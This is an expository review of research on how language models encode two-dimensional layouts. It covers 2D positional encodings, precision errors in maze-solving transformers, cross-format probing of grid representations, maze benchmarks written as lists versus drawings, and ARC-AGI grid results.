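A language model could use two-dimensional positions for all its text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each token a row number and a column number, and starting a new row at every line break. A step down in a drawn grid is then always one row, whatever the grid's width.

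Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on copying. A model that writes the copy under the original can attend to the same column in the row above, or to one at a fixed offset. One-layer models trained only on this task perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those in training. The researchers also pretrained models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text. After fine-tuning, these models copied better than models with standard rotary encoding and did about as well on common-sense questions.

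That makes two-dimensional positions a realistic option for language models, and they might also help with drawn mazes. But a model can copy a maze perfectly without representing which cells connect. Column positions are also counted in tokens, so a tokenizer that merges neighbouring cells would still misalign the rows.

The text of a table cell often takes several tokens, and a table-specific encoding can give all of them the same row and column. *TableLoRA* (2025) adds small learned vectors for the row and column indices to a language model's layers, and sets both indices to zero for text outside the table. *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) compares models with and without such vectors, and tries positions that restart in each cell.

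Encoding positions in two dimensions doesn't always improve accuracy much. For reading text in photographs, *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026) reports average accuracies of 86.8% with two-dimensional rotary encoding, 86.5% with the one-dimensional version and 85.9% with no positional encoding. Short signs usually have one line of text, so there may be little vertical structure to encode.

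Encoding rows and columns doesn't help when the input describes a walk. After one step north and one step south, an ordinary encoding has advanced by two positions, although the walker is back at the start. *MapFormer* (2025) comes closest to making the positional encoding itself the map. It lets the input determine how far the encoding rotates, so the model can learn to add up movements and track the walker's location.

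### Rounding errors in large mazes

An encoding can also fail because the computer stores it too imprecisely. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, trained models with 8 million parameters to fill in hidden parts of a maze's solution, using rotary encoding. On 30×30 mazes, they compared positions stored as 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

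| Training set | 16-bit positions | 32-bit positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mazes, tested on the same mazes | 50% | 100% |
| 100,000 mazes | 40% | 93.8% |

With 16 bits, the models generally found the right route but skipped some cells and repeated others. They had probably learned enough about the maze to plan the path, but confused neighbouring positions when writing it out. This explanation is an inference, because Nolte and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

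The 16-bit models may fail because their number format rounds large position numbers. A standard 16-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers from there to 4,096. If each connection in a maze takes four tokens, as in the format Spies and colleagues used, the connection list for a 20×20 maze has 1,596 tokens and the list for a 25×25 maze has 2,496. With 100 training mazes, the 16-bit models began to fail at 25×25. If rounding is the cause, adding irrelevant text before a smaller maze should produce the same skipped and repeated cells once the maze's path passes position 2,048.

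## Does a model hold the same map when a grid is written differently?

The maze solvers in the previous section were each trained on one text format, so their maps can't show whether training on a different format would have produced the same map. A general language model can read many formats. If it builds the same map from a list of coordinates and a drawn grid, its hidden states should encode the same locations for both, even though the two texts share few tokens. Researchers test this by rewriting the prompt while keeping the model fixed, so any difference they find comes from the input.

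Here is one position in a 5×5 grid, with an agent A and a goal G, written in three ways:

```
coordinates:   {"grid": [5, 5], "agent": [1, 3], "goal": [4, 0]}

characters:    ....G
               .....
               .....
               .A...
               .....

prose:         The first row has four empty cells, then the goal.
               The second and third rows are empty. The fourth row
               has an empty cell, then the agent, then three empty
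               cells. The fifth row is empty.
```

Columns and rows count from 0 at the top left, so the agent has to go three cells right and three up. With coordinates, a model only has to compare 1 with 4 and 3 with 0. In the character grid, if every character and line break is one token, the goal is 15 tokens before the agent. But for an agent in the last column, 15 tokens back is two rows up and three columns to the left, so the model can't use the distance without knowing the agent's column.

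### Six formats for one task

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had six Llama 3 models with 1 to 90 billion parameters guide an agent to a goal in such a grid. Two formats gave coordinates, as JSON (a common data format) or in chess notation. Two drew the grid, with symbols or with words, and two described it in prose, by rows or by columns. The model chose a direction, received the new state and chose again, for up to ten moves. Each model had 100 trials per format.

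The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached the goal about 10% of the time, close to chance, except with JSON. The two largest models succeeded in more than 74% of trials in every format, and the 90-billion model reached 98% with JSON. Format mattered most for the models in between. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 66% of trials with JSON but only 30% with the symbol grid, which was its best result among the formats without coordinates. The same model scored 59% when Martorell later repeated the JSON trials, so these figures are uncertain by several points, but the gap between formats is much larger.

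### Probes that fail on other formats

Martorell then looked for a map inside Llama 3.1 8B. For each format and layer, he fitted a regression to predict 50 values from the hidden state averaged over all the prompt's tokens. Half the values marked the agent's cell with a 1 and the other cells with a 0, and the other half marked the goal's cell in the same way. On hidden states not used to fit the regression, the predictions were best around layer 5 of 32 for coordinates and prose, but around layer 10 for drawn grids. The model may need the extra layers to work out rows and columns that the other formats supply more directly.

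A regression trained on one format did badly on the others, though less badly on the other format of the same type, for example from JSON to chess notation. Transfer was generally better in the last layer, but even there no regression did significantly better on another format than one trained on shuffled positions. The digit probes that Levy and Geva trained on numerals transferred much better, correctly decoding 35 of 51 number words.

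Poor transfer is weaker evidence for separate maps than it looks, partly because of how the test scores predictions:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. Each cell contains the agent in roughly one state out of 25, so its values have a variance of only about 0.04. Suppose two formats produce the same map, but one also adds a constant vector to every hidden state. If that vector raises all the predictions by 0.8, $R^2$ falls from 1 to about −16, even though the predicted differences between cells are still correct. Some of the transfer scores were so low that Martorell cut off the colour scale at −15. Subtracting each format's average hidden state before the test would show how much of the failure comes from such a shift.

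The regressions also had little data. There were 150 to 500 states per format, while a hidden state in this model has 4,096 entries. Every regression fitted its training data perfectly, so it could easily have relied on quirks of one format's wording.

### Units that respond in every format

The same study also found signs of a shared code. Martorell tested each entry of the hidden state in each layer, here called a unit, for a correlation with some property of the agent's position. These units passed the test in all six formats:

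| Property of the agent's position | Shared units | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Column (x) | 448 | middle and late layers |
| Row (y) | 258 | earliest layers |
| On the border or not | 373 | middle layers |
| In one particular cell | 0 | – |

Shared units and poor transfer are compatible because the two tests measure different things. The regressions use an average over the whole prompt, most of which is specific to the format. The unit tests use the hidden state at the point where the model starts to give its decision, after attention could have gathered the relevant information. The required answer also has the same form in every format.

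The unit test is also more lenient. It counts a unit as shared if the unit's activation correlates with the column in every format, even if the activation rises from left to right in JSON and falls in drawn grids. A regression that relied on this unit would swap left and right when fitted on one of these formats and applied to the other.

The regressions had to identify single cells, and even units that behave identically in all formats wouldn't be enough for that. A unit that rises steadily with the column number is highest at the right edge, and no weighted sum of such units can single out a middle column. The model could therefore represent left and right coarsely in the same way across formats and still fail the transfer test completely. The shared column units are also only about 0.3% of the 131,072 units in all layers.

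It is less certain that the shared units represent position. An agent in the last column never needs to go right, so its position correlates with the correct move in every format. Some of the units may therefore encode the model's next move instead. Comparing states with different positions but the same chosen move would distinguish units that encode position from units that encode the move.

In all six formats, the activity of another 286 units correlated with whether the chosen move was correct. These units were also more active on unrelated questions about where things are, such as a book on a shelf, than on other questions. The position units showed no such difference.

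Martorell also tested whether the model depends on these units. With JSON prompts, setting the 286 units to zero changed the success rate from 59% to 55%, and setting the shared position units to zero gave 62%. Chance could explain either change. The model evidently doesn't depend on the shared units when the prompt gives coordinates, but the test did not cover drawn grids or prose, where it might rely on them more.

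All these internal results come from a model that succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials with the word grid and the column descriptions. Larger models handle every format well and might share much more across formats, but Martorell lacked the computing power to probe those models.

### Mazes as lists and as drawings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared two formats on a harder task. They gave four commercial models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and the target in opposite corners. One format listed the connections between cells, such as (0,0) <--> (0,1). The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with # for walls and a full stop for open cells. The models had to write the shortest path as a list of coordinates, either directly or after reasoning step by step. On 5×5 mazes, they got this share right:

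| Model | List, direct | Drawing, direct | List, step by step | Drawing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models. They reason that a model with an abstract map should do about equally well however the maze is written.

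A model could have a good planner that works with any map and still fail on drawings because it misreads them. It has to build a map before it can use one, and a list makes that easier because each entry contains a whole connection. In a drawing, the model has to find two cells and check what lies between them, and for a vertical connection the relevant characters are in different rows. A drawing also needs characters for the walls between cells, so a 5×5 maze takes at least 9×9 characters, and the model may have to convert the positions it sees into the coordinates the answer requires.

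A model may not need a map to solve a maze written as a list. It can look up every entry that contains the current cell, write down the neighbours and repeat until it reaches the target. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini about distances in listed mazes, it wrote out searches like this. That would explain why step-by-step reasoning helped it so much with lists and not at all with drawings. Without that reasoning, Gemini did better with drawings, so the results don't show that it simply understands one format and not the other.

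The scores on drawings are also surprisingly similar across models. With step-by-step reasoning, the four models got between 26% and 34% of the 5×5 drawings right, and between 10% and 14% of the 9×9 ones. On 5×5 lists, they ranged from 30% to 86%. This suggests that something in the test, such as the way the mazes were drawn or the coordinates the answer required, lowered all four models' scores. The scoring could also contribute, because an answer had to match the reference path exactly, even though the mazes contained loops and could have more than one shortest path. But that can't explain most of the gap between drawings and lists, since Gemini matched 86% of the reference paths when given the same mazes as lists.

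GPT-5-mini's results are another reason not to equate these scores with spatial knowledge. It wrote the correct path for only about 30% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists, but when Li and colleagues asked it which of two cells was closer by path in mazes of the same size and format, it answered every question correctly.

Those questions came in sets of four, with the last repeating the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the repeated answer from scratch, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models don't build up spatial knowledge. But a person who counts the steps again may still have a map in mind. DeepSeek-Chat's results are better evidence of inconsistency. On 5×5 mazes, it answered the repeated question correctly 50% of the time when the question came first and 84% when it came last.

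Li and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the models' answers and that a model may encode the layout without using it reliably. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes and causal interventions to study hidden states for descriptions of object positions, and concluded that language models encode space linearly. One could test whether two formats share a map by taking the hidden states that encode the agent's position in a coordinate prompt and pasting them into a prompt with a drawn grid. If the model then moved as if the agent were at the position from the coordinate prompt, the two formats would share at least the part of the map that the model uses to choose its moves.

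### Written grids in ARC-AGI-2

Current models can work with written grids very accurately. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the ARC puzzles in the previous section, and an answer counts only if every cell of the grid is right. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that the best commercial model it had verified at the end of 2025 scored 37.6%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

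These models read the grids as text. ARC Prize describes the format as two-dimensional JSON arrays of integers, in which each number from 0 to 9 stands for a colour. A row might be [1,0,0,4,5,6]. Commas separate the digits, so even a tokenizer that groups digits in threes gives each cell its own token.

Separators may help even when the tokenizer splits every digit. In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) gave models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same ARC grids in nine text and image formats and asked them to describe each one. In one puzzle, Gemini located all five isolated cells correctly when spaces separated the digits. When each row was an unbroken string of digits, it placed one cell a column too far right. This is a single example, but a small reading error like this would ruin a path through a maze.

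The high scores show that a sequence of tokens can be a suitable format for two-dimensional puzzles. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas had objected to the format when writing about earlier models. The scores also make failures on drawn mazes weak evidence that language models in general can't recover a layout from text. But they don't contradict Li and colleagues' measurements, which used different models and tasks.

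The official ARC tests use just one format, which models may know well, so the results don't show that a model builds the same map from every format. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model and suspects that this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, though it can't tell how much.

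The choice of digits can affect the rule a model finds. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so a person looking at the coloured grid would not see this order.

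Switching from text to images had a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles as text but only 5.6% as images, with the same reasoning effort and no tools. People, who saw images, solved 73%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, yet a substantial share of the rules they wrote captured the intended idea. Beger and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on images underestimates what the models understand. The same could be true of drawn mazes, where Li and colleagues scored only the final path.
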